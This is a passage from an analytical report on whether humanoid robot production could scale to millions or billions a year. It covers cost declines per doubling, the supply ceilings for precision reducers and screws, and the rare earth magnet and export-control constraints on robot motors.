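| Industrial robots, North American price after inflation | 1990–2019 | 9 to 11 years | 35–42% |
| Advanced industrial robots, Japanese price | 1980–1985 | 13 months | 10% |
| Unitree four-legged robots, production cost | 2023–2025 | 9 months | 17% |
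| Unitree humanoids, production cost | 2024–2025 | 3 months | 7% |
| Chinese humanoid parts, Bank of America forecast | 2025–2030 | 9 months | 10% |

The high long-run rate of 37% comes from slow growth, while the fast-growing cases all fall between 7% and 17%. This would be expected if some of the progress comes with time, regardless of volume. The long-run rate is therefore unsuitable for predicting costs in a sudden scale-up. At 37%, the $50,000 robot from the solar comparison would cost about $120 after 13 doublings, roughly the number needed to reach a billion robots a year.

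For a robot of fixed size and ability, a cost decline of 10 to 20% per doubling seems reasonable, with 15% as a central guess. The central guess is a little above the rates in most of the fast-growing cases because those prices and costs are not adjusted for improvements in the robots. At 15%, a $50,000 robot would cost about $9,800 after ten doublings and $6,000 after thirteen.

The starting count matters about as much as the rate. Those ten doublings begin from Counterpoint's 54,000 humanoids, most of which went to stages, classrooms and laboratories. If only the 4,000 or so that went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026 count as relevant experience, reaching the same 55 million takes nearly fourteen doublings, and the cost at 15% per doubling falls to about $5,400. The right starting count is probably somewhere between the two, because factory robots use the same motors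 and joints as dancing robots but have to last much longer.

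## Whether gears, screws and motors limit production

Joints account for 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, and they may also limit how many humanoids companies can build. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories now make enough suitable gearboxes for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if all of them were used for that purpose. Makers already ship humanoids at a rate of 64,000 a year, and three more doublings would reach that figure. Whether gearbox supply would then limit production depends on how fast gear makers can expand and how many gears designers can do without.

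### How a joint produces force

Engineers measure turning force, or torque, in newton-metres. To hold a 10 kg box 60 cm out from its shoulder, a robot needs about 59 newton-metres at that joint, plus whatever the weight of the arm requires. A small motor might supply 0.6. A reducer makes up the difference:

T_joint = η × N × T_motor

N is the gear ratio, the number of turns the motor makes for each turn of the joint, and η is the share of the motor's power left after friction in the gears. With N at 100 and no losses, a motor torque of 0.6 newton-metres becomes 60 newton-metres at the joint. A motor running at 3,000 turns a minute then turns the joint at 30 turns a minute, or half a turn a second, which is fast enough for most work.

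A high ratio also makes the joint hard to push back. Anything that moves the arm has to spin the motor N times as fast, and the gears multiply the motor's resistance by N again on the way out:

J_joint = N² × J_motor

J is the moment of inertia, which measures how strongly something resists a change in its rotation. At a gear ratio N of 100, the motor's inertia is 10,000 times as large when measured at the joint's output. The gears also multiply the motor's friction by N and add their own. Such a joint hardly gives when a foot lands badly or a hand hits someone, so the gear teeth take the shock. Outside forces also barely change the motor's current, so designers often add a torque sensor.

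Quasi-direct drive avoids much of this by using a ratio of roughly 10 or less. To hold the same box at 10:1, the motor has to supply 5.9 newton-metres. A motor ten times as long could do it. Its rotor would have ten times the inertia, so it would add 1,000 times the small motor's inertia to the arm, instead of 10,000 times. But it would need ten times as much magnet and copper, and it would give off about ten times as much heat while holding the box still, because the same current would run through ten times as much wire. Designers reduce the extra material and heat by using wide, flat motors, because for a given length, torque grows with the square of the radius, while magnet mass grows only in proportion to the radius.

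### Why precision gears are slow to make

In a planetary gearbox, a central sun gear drives several planet gears, which roll around inside a toothed ring. With 20 teeth on the sun and 100 on the ring, the frame that holds the planets turns once for every six turns of the sun. The planets share the load only if they are nearly identical, since one that is slightly too large carries most of it. A tenth of a degree of slack between the teeth in the shoulder also lets a hand 60 cm away move by about a millimetre.

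In a cycloidal gearbox, an off-centre shaft pushes a lobed disc around inside a ring of pins. If the disc has 39 lobes and the ring has 40 pins, each turn of the shaft moves the disc back by one lobe, which gives a reduction ratio of 39. Many lobes press on the pins at once, so the gearbox survives shocks well, but a poor fit at some pins overloads the others.

A strain wave gear, also called a harmonic drive or harmonic reducer, has an oval plug that turns inside a thin steel cup with teeth on its outside. The plug bends the cup so that its teeth mesh with a rigid ring at two opposite points. With 200 teeth on the cup and 202 on the ring, each turn of the plug moves the cup back by two teeth, so one compact stage gives a reduction ratio of 100 with almost no slack. The cup flexes twice per turn, or 360,000 times an hour at 3,000 turns a minute, and a small flaw in the steel can grow into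 a crack.

A planetary roller screw turns rotation into a straight push. Threaded rollers sit between a threaded shaft and a nut, and the nut moves along the shaft as the shaft turns. The force is 2π times the torque divided by the distance the nut moves per turn. One newton-metre on a screw that advances 5 mm per turn gives over 1,250 newtons before friction, enough to lift about 128 kg. The rollers touch the shaft along many threads at once, so the screw can carry more load than a ball screw of the same size, which uses steel balls instead of rollers. The threads must match each other closely to share the load.

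Gear and screw makers harden the steel to resist wear. Hardening distorts it slightly, so they usually grind the critical surfaces back to shape. Peng Ruitao of Xiangtan University describes grinding as slow and expensive for the ball screws in humanoid joints, according to Global Times' *Chinese scientists achieve major breakthrough in precision machining research* (2026). Peng's team studied hard turning, which cuts the hardened steel directly with a tool. Denain and Rivière point out that this work is less demanding than making computer chips, because the tolerances are micrometres rather than nanometres and the factories need no clean rooms.

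### The ceilings and how firm they are

Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number in a typical humanoid. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids at six per robot. They make about 2 million cycloidal reducers, also enough for 500,000 humanoids at four per robot. The last column of the table below compares each limit with the rate of shipments in the third quarter of 2026.

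| Part | Humanoids a year that present output could supply | Multiple of the present rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 8 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 8 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 16 |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 20 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 20 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 23 |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million | 39 |
| Lead screws | 2.5 million | 39 |
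| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 59 |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 71 |

Manufacturers make about 12 million strain wave reducers a year, and the production ceiling based on that output implies 12 per robot. With other types included, each robot has 22 reducers, near the bottom of the usual range of 20 to 40. Motors are plentiful, and cameras, bearings and wiring are even more so. Denain and Rivière think their figures for motors, screws, sensors and encoders are probably too low, since manufacturers publish little about their output.

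The reducer ceilings are too high in one respect, because they leave no reducers for other machines. Industrial robot arms use the same gears. If half of the 600,000 arms that factories installed in 2025 had four cycloidal reducers each, they took 1.2 million of the 2 million, leaving enough for 200,000 humanoids. Four-legged robots also compete for reducers, and their ceiling of 750,000 a year implies four planetary reducers each. In Denain and Rivière's example of a demand shock at the end of 2027, factories are making 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 four-legged robots a year when the shock begins. Together these would need 3.2 million planetary reducers a year, slightly more than the world makes now.

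Real robots may contain fewer precision gears than this parts list suggests. Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) cites estimates that China's market for strain wave reducers was worth 3.8 billion yuan in 2025 and that 1.4 million of them went into robots there. That works out to about 2,700 yuan each, which is too high because the market total includes reducers used in other machines. Denain and Rivière's figures imply that a four-legged robot has eight. Even at half that price, eight would cost about 10,900 yuan, and Unitree spends only 13,100 yuan to make an entire four-legged robot. Its robots almost certainly use something cheaper, so much of the gearing already in use is missing from statistics on precision reducers.

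The number of joints also varies between designs. *Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics and Industrial Machinery*, submitted to a US trade inquiry by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists 20 to 30 or more actuators for a humanoid. The 500,000 figure is best read as a sign that supply would become tight somewhere between a few hundred thousand and about a million humanoids a year if suppliers did nothing.

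### What dexterous hands would add

Denain and Rivière based their parts list on a cheap to mid-range robot with simple hands. Tesla's current Optimus is much more complicated. McKinsey counts 28 actuators in its body and 50 in its hands, whereas Denain and Rivière put 50 in each hand. The total is therefore 78 or 128, which is 2.8 or 4.6 times as many as in the body alone. If hands like these tripled the need for every kind of reducer, the production ceiling would fall from 500,000 robots a year to about 170,000, less than three times the present rate.

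Making robot fingers would probably strain a different set of suppliers, because finger gears and motors are much smaller than those in a shoulder or knee. A factory that makes knee gearboxes can't simply switch to making finger parts. Li Xiaoyu, founder of the materials company Qingdao Yunlu, said at the World Robot Conference in August 2026 that motors only 8 or even 6 millimetres across need better materials as well as better manufacturing (*世界机器人大会上，专家热议*, China's Science and Technology Daily, 2026).

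The early market may not need such hands. Denain and Rivière expect the first demand to come from logistics, warehouses and light manufacturing, and they note that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. A robot with two grippers would do less than a person, but that may be acceptable for the first few million robots.

### Whether reducers are really the bottleneck

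Alden disagrees with Denain and Rivière, at least about the West. He and his colleague Amelia Michael argued in a paper that precision reducers are not a bottleneck in the Western robotics supply chain, and the evidence on present supply supports their view. Western humanoids tend to use strain wave gears. The Japanese group Harmonic Drive dominates that market and has plants in Japan, Massachusetts and Germany. After an expansion in 2022, one of the Japanese plants could make 220,000 units a month (about 2.6 million a year), according to The Body Problem's *Sinew*, an essay that draws on trade data and company filings.

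Chinese makers account for 80 to 97% of humanoids, so all other makers together build between 2,000 and 13,000 a year. At 28 strain wave gears each, those robots would use at most about 360,000 gears, roughly a seventh of what that one plant can make. The Body Problem concludes that American companies lack the volume to justify building local suppliers, and that Chinese suppliers are cheaper and faster. Tesla reportedly buys strain wave gears from the Chinese company Leaderdrive.

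Denain and Rivière's concern also applies to the West at larger volumes. A million Western humanoids a year would need 12 to 28 million strain wave gears, the output of five to eleven such plants.

McKinsey does see a bottleneck, but in different parts. It rates strain wave gears, planetary roller screws and six-axis force sensors as the riskiest. Strain wave gears need special tooling and measuring equipment, and buyers test them at length before accepting a new supplier. Each force sensor needs careful calibration, which few firms are equipped to do. McKinsey thinks makers can expand production of cycloidal gearboxes more easily, and it considers motors a low risk because car and appliance makers already use them in huge numbers. The disagreement arises partly because Denain and Rivière looked at how many parts factories make now, while McKinsey looked at which suppliers would find it hardest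 to make more.

Denain and Rivière's count of 12 million strain wave gears also looks high. Harmonic Drive's expanded plant and the shipments for robots in China add up to about 4 million a year. The other 8 million would have to come from the group's remaining plants, smaller makers and Chinese sales for other machines. The Body Problem puts the group's share of the world market at roughly 85%, which would mean the smaller makers supply little. If world output were only 4 million, strain wave gears would be enough for about 330,000 humanoids and would run out before planetary gears, as McKinsey's ranking suggests. This assumes 12 strain wave gears per robot, and many Chinese humanoids probably have far fewer.

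Supply is also concentrated, which makes it more vulnerable than world totals suggest. Harmonic Drive and another Japanese company, Nabtesco, make about 70% of strain wave and cycloidal reducers, according to IndustryWeek's *The Robotics Supply Chain Already Has Winners and Losers*. China imports about 90% of its ball screws and 70% of its precision actuators, according to a US congressional commission's report cited in The Body Problem. China is moving quickly to replace these imports. Leaderdrive's share of the Chinese market for strain wave gears has roughly tripled since 2018.

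### How fast suppliers are expanding

Denain and Rivière think it is reasonable to expect reducer output to reach at least twice today's level by 2028 and four times by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. Doubling in three years requires growth of 26% a year. The research firm Zhiyan Consulting expects China's market for strain wave reducers to grow at that rate from 2025 to 2026, from 3.8 billion yuan to 4.8 billion. If that pace continued, the market would be just over three times as large by 2030, a little short of fourfold. But these figures cover only the value of sales in China, and if prices are falling, the number of gears is growing faster.

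Another firm, China Insights Consultancy, forecasts that shipments of strain wave reducers for robots in China will rise from 1.4 million in 2025 to 20.7 million in 2030, nearly fifteen times as many. Whether this implies faster growth in total output than Denain and Rivière's fourfold increase depends again on the disputed world total. The extra 19 million would make output 2.6 times as large by 2030 if the base is 12 million, but nearly six times as large if it is 4 million. Even if none went to industrial robots, 20.7 million reducers would supply at most 1.7 million humanoids at 12 each, which fits the bottom of Denain and Rivière's range.

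Company news from 2026 suggests steady growth rather than a rush. Apex Dynamics, a Taiwanese company, reported double-digit profit growth for the first half of the year, led by its reducers (Liao, 2026, *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers*). TBI Motion has begun shipping parts for humanoid robots in small batches amid intense price pressure (Liao, 2026, *TBI Motion taps humanoid robot demand with small-batch shipments*). Suppliers could raise prices if parts were scarce, so this pressure suggests there was no shortage in mid-2026.

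Planned actuator capacity is still small compared with forecasts of rapid growth. Hyundai Mobis, which will supply Boston Dynamics, plans to make about 350,000 actuators a year by 2028, according to the website Live in the Future. In 2025 Figure set out to scale up to 100,000 robots and 3 million actuators over four years, or 30 actuators per robot. At that ratio, Hyundai Mobis's planned output would be enough for about 12,000 humanoids a year.

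According to McKinsey, suppliers won't build dedicated production lines while orders are small, and robot makers can't promise large orders until parts get cheaper. Robot makers also use different designs, so a supplier can't make one part for everyone. Slim profit margins keep new firms out of many parts markets, according to CSET's *Physical AI*. A sudden jump in demand would remove most of these obstacles at once. A robot's twelve strain wave gears, at 2,700 yuan each, cost about $4,600. If the price rose tenfold, the robot would cost about $42,000 more, which is a small sum for a machine that does several people's work. Buyers of humanoids could therefore outbid almost everyone else for gears while suppliers built new factories, although some of those outbid would be makers of the industrial arms that robot factories need.

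### Whether output could grow ten- to thirtyfold

Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could plausibly raise reducer output to 10 to 30 times today's level, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. If output grows at their slower baseline pace until the shock at the end of 2027, it would by then be about 1.6 times today's level. Reaching 10 times today's level by the end of 2030 would then take 1.85-fold growth each year, and reaching 30 times would take nearly 2.7-fold. Soviet tank production grew 1.9-fold a year in the Second World War and American fighter production 2.8-fold, so gear output could reach this range, but only by growing at a wartime pace.

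The supply of planetary reducers may still be too small for both humanoids and four-legged robots. Denain and Rivière's central estimate for the end of 2030 is 8 to 15 million four-legged robots a year. They also consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and new factories finish on time. At four planetary reducers per four-legged robot and six per humanoid, this would take 62 to 120 million reducers a year, or 21 to 40 times today's output. Robot makers could not reach both production levels at once unless many four-legged robots use simpler gears, which seems likely.

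New methods could make the expansion easier. Chen Xiangbin, who runs the Chinese business of the German parts maker Schaeffler, told the August conference that the industry still mostly machines the reducers for humanoids, apparently strain wave ones, and that this is slow at large scale. Schaeffler has found a way to stamp them instead. A press shapes metal in a single blow, so it can make parts far faster than a cutting machine, but the durability of the stamped gears is still unproven. Chen also said that workers need dozens of bolts to assemble a single joint. A robot with 22 joints therefore needs hundreds of bolts, which a redesign could reduce.

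Testing would be harder to speed up. Proving at normal load that a gear lasts 10,000 hours takes nearly 14 months of continuous running. Heavier loads can shorten the test, but they don't always cause the same failures as real work. A supplier that ships millions of gears from a new process before testing is finished risks having to replace them all.

Building a billion humanoids a year would require 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times today's output. Reaching that level would take eleven doublings, or nearly eight years at the fastest pace in Denain and Rivière's range. To reach it in Todd's five years, gear makers would have to double output every five and a half months from now on, or designers would have to use fewer precision gears.

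### Trading gears for magnets

Chinese humanoids tend to use quasi-direct drives, according to Alden, because Chinese companies can buy magnets cheaply and a larger motor lets them leave out expensive reducers. Western companies tend to choose small motors with high gear ratios. In Alden's view, each side has adapted to the parts available in its own market, so the number of reducers per robot partly reflects their price. If reducers became scarce, more companies would choose designs that need fewer of them.

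Quasi-direct drives still contain gears, usually a planetary set with a low ratio. These are much easier to make than strain wave gears, and they resemble the planetary sets in conventional automatic gearboxes, which car suppliers have mass-produced for decades. This is a better argument for converting the car industry than Todd's comparison of weights, because it concerns a part that robots and cars both need. Robot joints must have less slack than car gearboxes, so suppliers would have to make a familiar kind of gear to tighter tolerances.

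Quasi-direct drive would not suit every joint. A wrist or finger has little room for a large motor, and a robot that holds heavy loads for long periods would run hot and drain its battery. It is most useful in the legs, where it also helps absorb the impact of footsteps. However, it requires more magnet material. Alden's estimates range from about 2 kg per robot with high gear ratios to 4.5 kg with quasi-direct drives. A Chinese maker short of gears could easily accept the increase, but a Western one would have to find the extra magnets in a market that China dominates.

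## Whether magnets and rare earths limit production

Building ten million humanoids a year would take about twenty times as many planetary reducers as factories make now. The magnets in their motors would use only about a tenth of the rare earth metal that producers sell. Reducers therefore look like the nearer limit. But a mine takes much longer to open than a reducer factory, and China refines most of the world's rare earths and makes nearly all of its strongest magnets.

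### What one robot needs

The NdFeB magnets in robot motors contain two kinds of rare earth. Neodymium and praseodymium, which the industry sells together as NdPr, supply the magnetism and make up over a quarter of most magnets by weight. Dysprosium and terbium, known as heavy rare earths, usually make up less than 5% and keep the magnet from permanently losing its magnetism when hot. This can happen when a robot lifts something heavy, because the motor's coils heat up and produce a field that opposes the magnet's. Adding dysprosium makes the magnet slightly weaker. One gram of terbium protects as well as 2.5 grams of dysprosium, and the heavy rare earth totals below use that conversion.

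Alden took his range of 2 to 4.5 kg of magnet per humanoid from published estimates. Robot makers don't disclose how heat-resistant their magnets are, so he inferred it from a motor that Kollmorgen sells for robot joints. The motor's copper coil can reach 155 °C, and the magnet stays cooler than the coil. Alden therefore assumed an even mix of two middle grades, H and SH, which withstand 120 °C and 150 °C.

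A US Department of Energy table lists 272 g of NdPr and 28 g of dysprosium in each kilogram of H-grade magnet, and 258 g and 42 g in SH. Alden halved the dysprosium figures to account for grain-boundary diffusion. A magnet starts to lose its magnetism at the surfaces of its tiny crystal grains, so the maker coats a finished magnet with dysprosium and heats it. The dysprosium seeps in along the boundaries between grains and does not have to be mixed through the whole alloy. With NdPr replacing the missing dysprosium, a kilogram of magnet averaged across the two grades holds about 282 g of NdPr and 17.5 g of dysprosium. A robot then holds 0.57 to 1.3 kg of NdPr and 35 to 79 g of dysprosium.

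The table shows how much each assumption changes the result. The rows on diffusion and heat grade use the middle of Alden's range, 3.25 kg of magnet.

| Assumption | NdPr per robot | Dysprosium per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of Alden's range | 0.92 kg | 57 g |
| High gear ratios, 2 kg of magnet | 0.57 kg | 35 g |
| Quasi-direct drive, 4.5 kg of magnet | 1.3 kg | 79 g |
| No grain-boundary diffusion | 0.86 kg | 114 g |
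| One heat grade higher | 0.89 kg | up to 85 g |
| One heat grade lower | 0.95 kg | as little as 28 g |

The NdPr estimate is fairly reliable because it depends almost entirely on the weight of the magnets. The dysprosium estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction because it also depends on the magnet grades, which nobody outside the robot companies knows.

Other estimates of magnet weight mostly fall within Alden's range. The Shanghai Metals Market (SMM) uses 2.55 kg per humanoid in *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook* (2026). Nandi (2026), in *Material Demand Shapes Robot and Drone Manufacturing*, reports up to 3.5 kg in Tesla's Optimus. Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robotics sector accelerates on multiple commercialization fronts in March* puts an advanced robot at about 4 kg. For rare earth content, Nikolic's estimate in *The next commodity battleground*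 is higher than Alden's, at 1 to 2 kg per robot compared with 0.6 to 1.35 kg.

Robots may need more magnet material as their hands improve. Adamas counts about 36 motors in the average humanoid so far and expects that to rise towards 78, about the number of joints it counts in a human body. Most of the extra motors would be in the fingers, though, and Alden thinks the hands hold only a modest share of a robot's magnet material.

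### How much of today's supply the robots would take

Producers sold about 87,000 tonnes of NdPr in 2024. They also sold 2,700 tonnes of dysprosium and 800 tonnes of terbium, which together are equivalent to about 4,700 tonnes of dysprosium. The next table compares these totals with what different numbers of robots would need, using the middle of Alden's range.

| Robots made a year | Magnet (tonnes) | NdPr (tonnes) | Share of 2024 NdPr | Share of 2024 heavy rare earths |
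|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 (late 2026) | 210 | 59 | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| 1.4 million (Goldman Sachs, 2035) | 4,600 | 1,300 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 10 million (Bank of America, 2035) | 32,500 | 9,200 | 11% | 12% |
| 100 million | 325,000 | 92,000 | 106% | 121% |
| 1 billion | 3.25 million | 920,000 | 11 times | 12 times |

If robot makers bought every tonne of rare earths on the market, they could build about 95 million robots a year before running out of neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr), and about 83 million before running out of heavy rare earths. Both figures are over 150 times the 500,000 humanoids a year that current reducer output allows.

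Making a billion robots a year while other users kept their present share would take about 12 times the 2024 supply of NdPr. That is far less than the 2,000-fold increase needed in planetary reducers, but still extraordinary for mining. To reach it in five years, NdPr output would have to grow 63% a year, doubling every 17 months. By contrast, demand for the four magnet metals has taken about a decade to double, according to the IEA's *Rare Earth Elements*.

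MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine in California, recently matched that pace, making 63% more NdPr oxide in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. But it made only 917 tonnes, and the whole industry would have to grow that fast for five years in a row.

Elon Musk predicts 10 billion humanoids by 2040. Adamas Intelligence's *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots* calculates that building them would use 186 years of current NdFeB magnet output. On Alden's middle figure, they would use about 106 years of current NdPr supply. The estimates probably differ because Adamas allows more magnet per robot and because some NdPr goes into products other than magnets. Robot production would have to double almost every year, so about half the robots would be built in 2040 alone, which would require 93 times the present magnet manufacturing capacity.

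Adamas Intelligence did the calculation to show how implausible the prediction is. Adamas itself forecasts less than 1% as many humanoids. Even so, its *Robotics remain the new frontier of medium- to long-term demand* forecasts that robotics will be the largest user of NdFeB magnets by 2040.

### The comparison with electric cars

Electric cars are the best guide to how the rare earth industry responds to a large new source of demand. Alden counts 21 million sold in 2025, with an average of 1.4 kg of magnet each, less than half as much as in a humanoid. Car motors run much hotter than robot motors, so their magnets contain 2.8 times as much heavy rare earth per kilogram. A car therefore needs about 1.2 times as much heavy rare earth as a robot.

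The electric car industry uses 31% of the world's heavy rare earths, as much as making 26 million robots a year would. On the same assumptions, making about 8 million robots a year would match the industry's use of neodymium and praseodymium (NdPr), which are light rare earths. Robots therefore need more light rare earths relative to heavy ones than electric cars do, so a large robot industry would shift demand towards the light ones, which are easier to find outside China.

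Sales of electric cars grew from 300,000 in 2014 to over 17 million in 2024, or about 50% a year, and the IEA reports that rare earth supply outpaced demand throughout the last decade. The industry thus met new demand equal to that of 8 million humanoids a year without a lasting shortage. This supports Denain and Rivière's figure of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, although that growth would take place in about three years instead of ten. It provides little evidence about Todd's billion, because electric cars never needed more than a fraction of the supply.

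Industrial arms already use substantial quantities of magnets too. SMM assumes 20 kg of magnets per arm and estimates that the arms China makes in 2026 will need about 18,300 tonnes, enough for 5.6 million humanoids.

### Ore in the ground

Rare earths are fairly common in the Earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to mine at a profit. The US Geological Survey puts world reserves at over 90 million tonnes of rare earth oxide, of which China has about half and Brazil nearly a quarter. If a fifth of that is NdPr, as is typical of the ores mined today, the reserves would be enough for about 17 billion robots. At a billion robots a year, they would last about 17 years with no recycling and no other users.

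Reserves are only the deposits that companies could mine profitably at the time of the survey, so they grow when prices rise or extraction improves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that people have used a tiny fraction of the accessible iron, copper, carbon, aluminium and silicon, and that companies could refine copper from poorer ore if they had to. It also says that valuable minerals people have used up are hard to name. Binder agrees that there are enough minerals for economies far larger than today's, and thinks only oil would truly run short, after the economy had grown severalfold.

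Adamas, by contrast, argues that mineral supply would limit a fleet of ten billion robots. At 60 kg each, the robots would weigh 600 million tonnes, while the world produces less than 30 million tonnes a year of copper, lithium, nickel, cobalt, graphite and rare earths combined. Adamas accepts that robots could help miners reach new deposits, but expects the added supply to be small compared with demand.

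The two sides are mostly answering different questions. The optimists are right that the Earth's crust holds enough material, and Adamas is right that mines produce far too little each year for billions of robots. The optimists' list of barely touched elements leaves out the rare earths, but rare-earth reserves are large enough for the first few billion robots.

Recycling would greatly reduce the need for newly mined ore once the fleet stopped growing, because each scrapped robot could supply most of the metal for its replacement. A fleet of three billion robots would contain about 2.8 million tonnes of NdPr. Recycling hardly helps while the fleet is growing fast, because few robots are old enough to scrap.

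Heavy rare earths are harder to assess. Clay deposits in southern China and Myanmar supplied 83% of mined dysprosium and terbium in 2024. Myanmar alone supplied over 40%, but the IEA found no reliable data on its reserves. A closure of its border with China also interrupted exports at the end of that year. Miners usually extract the metals by pouring chemicals through the clay, which can pollute soil and water for years.

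### Refineries and magnet plants

Turning ore into a magnet takes a long chain of factories. Refiners dissolve the ore and separate the rare earths from one another, which is difficult because they are chemically similar. Other plants turn the resulting oxides into metal and the metal into alloy. Magnet makers grind the alloy into powder, press it into shape in a magnetic field, heat it until the grains fuse, then cut and coat the result.

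Mines take the longest to develop, an average of 17.9 years for those that opened between 2020 and 2024, according to S&P Global (2026). Such averages normally count from the discovery of the deposit, so they include years of exploration, permits and fundraising that a government could shorten. Expanding an existing mine or finishing a planned one is quicker. If demand for robots jumped at the end of 2027, most of the extra metal before 2031 would have to come from projects already under way.

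Magnet plants can be built faster, at least in China. *Rare earth magnet race risks global oversupply* (Gibson, 2026) reports that one Chinese company is building a factory to make 100,000 tonnes of magnets a year. That would be enough for about 31 million robots. The factory would need 28,000 tonnes of NdPr a year, nearly a third of what the world sold in 2024. At that scale, the supply of NdPr would limit robot production before the number of magnet factories did.

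Separation plants can also be very large. Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* describes one that opened in Inner Mongolia in 2024 and can separate over 106,000 tonnes of rare earth oxide a year, nearly half of what the world used that year. But Chinese output depends on political decisions as well as price, because the government sets yearly quotas for rare earth mining and separation. By 2024 it had assigned these quotas to two state-owned groups.

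The market-research firm IDTechEx expects magnet capacity to grow faster than demand. According to Gibson, it forecasts that demand will rise by half in ten years and that factories will use only 59% of their capacity in 2037. On those numbers, the unused capacity could produce about as much magnet material as the world buys today, enough for tens of millions of robots. IDTechEx's demand forecast already includes some humanoids, so the spare capacity would be available if demand suddenly rose above the forecast.

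Opening enough mines and refineries within five years would probably be much harder than paying for them. Arafura has raised $911 million for a mine that should produce 4,400 tonnes of NdPr oxide a year, according to SMM. That is enough for about 4 million robots. Supplying a billion robots a year would take over 240 such mines, costing at least $220 billion. If each robot sold for $10,000, one year's sales would be $10 trillion.

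Companies that mine NdPr also produce cerium and lanthanum, which sell for very little. The IEA calls this the "basket problem", because the supply of one rare earth can't adjust to its price independently of the others. Producing twelve times as much NdPr would also produce roughly twelve times as much cerium, far more than buyers want. This surplus should have a limited effect on the industry's economics, because the four magnet metals already provide 96% of its revenue. The extra waste would be a greater difficulty, since many rare earth ores also contain radioactive thorium and uranium.

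### Access outside China

China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, refined 91% of them and made 94% of sintered magnets, the strong kind that motors need. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* reports that exports fell sharply in April and May, and that some carmakers in the United States and Europe cut output or temporarily closed plants. China later granted licences and exports recovered, but magnets made elsewhere still sold at a significant premium.

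Within weeks, Musk told investors that the new licensing rules had also affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot, according to Baystreet.ca's *Robot Wars*. Tesla was making few robots at the time, so licensing can quickly delay even a company that needs only small amounts of magnet. Tesla eventually aims to make a million Optimus robots a year, according to Argus Media. At 3.5 kg of magnet each, they would need about 61 tonnes of dysprosium a year, a little over 1% of world supply.

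In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, covering five more rare earths, processing equipment and technology. They also required a licence for parts made abroad with Chinese rare earths or technology, so a Japanese motor with Chinese dysprosium in its magnets would have needed one. China suspended these controls for a year in November 2025, but the April licence requirements stayed in force. On 9 November 2026 the commerce ministry extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

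The two governments may extend it again. Ten days later, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to keep the trade truce that expires in January, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The existing licences are still in dispute. The presidents made no headway on export restrictions in September (Fulco, *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit*). In November, American officials were still pressing China to do what it had promised a year before (Acharya and Lawder, *US urges China to meet rare earths commitments ahead of Trump-Xi meetings*, 2026).

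For a robot maker outside China, neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr) is easier to get than heavy rare earths. Alden estimates that refineries outside China produce about 7,800 tonnes of NdPr a year, enough for over 8 million robots if nobody else bought any, and that mines outside China and Myanmar produce about twice as much. China doesn't restrict exports of refined NdPr. Almost no one outside China's sphere of influence produces heavy rare earths. A maker could avoid China's April export licences by using magnets without the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium, but its motors would have to run cooler, so the robot would lift less or pause more often.

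Grain-boundary diffusion, which halves the dysprosium in Alden's estimate, is also harder to adopt outside China. The IEA found only one non-Chinese supplier of the equipment, which reportedly costs more than ten times as much as Chinese equipment and takes longer to deliver. A Western magnet maker without the process would need about 114 g of dysprosium per robot instead of 57 g.

Governments and companies are spending heavily on new capacity. The US government has put $7 billion into the industry, and IDTechEx forecasts that American magnet output will grow more than twentyfold by 2037. Brazil's Serra Verde mine, the only significant source of heavy rare earths outside Asia, has a target of 6,400 tonnes of oxides a year by the end of 2027. The American company REalloys plans to open a plant in early 2027 that turns heavy rare earth oxides into metal, according to S&P Global. China's share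 of refining fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, and the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) projects a fall to 70% by 2035.

Much of the new American output already has a buyer in the US military, which must stop using magnets of Chinese origin from January 2027. The REalloys plant is meant to help meet that requirement. Robot makers would have to outbid the armed forces and their suppliers or wait for later plants.

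Companies have also announced more mining than refining or magnet-making capacity outside China. By 2035, the announced mines could produce about 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year, the refineries less than 40,000, and the metal and magnet plants about 18,000. If it all went into robots, 18,000 tonnes would be enough for about 18 million a year. The IEA expects other users outside China to want far more than that, so magnet plants there would need to expand sixfold beyond the growth already planned at existing sites, even without a robot boom. The equipment for such plants can take several years to arrive.

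The glut predicted by IDTechEx and the shortage predicted by the IEA can both happen, because most of the spare capacity would be in China and a company that couldn't get a Chinese export licence would gain nothing from it. Cheap Chinese magnets could also prolong the shortage elsewhere by making new factories unprofitable, which is why the US government has promised some producers a minimum price.

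### Motors with fewer rare earths or none

A robot maker that couldn't get enough NdFeB magnets could use ferrite, a cheap iron-based ceramic. A ferrite magnet is only about a third as strong, so the motor has to be bigger. Alden estimates that a ferrite motor must weigh about 30% more to produce the same torque, and thinks such motors could work in most joints but not in the small ones, especially in the hands. If the motors in an 80 kg robot weighed 15 kg, the switch would add 4.5 kg. The robot would use more energy to move, and its heavier limbs would be slower and hit harder, but these drawbacks are acceptable for much factory work.

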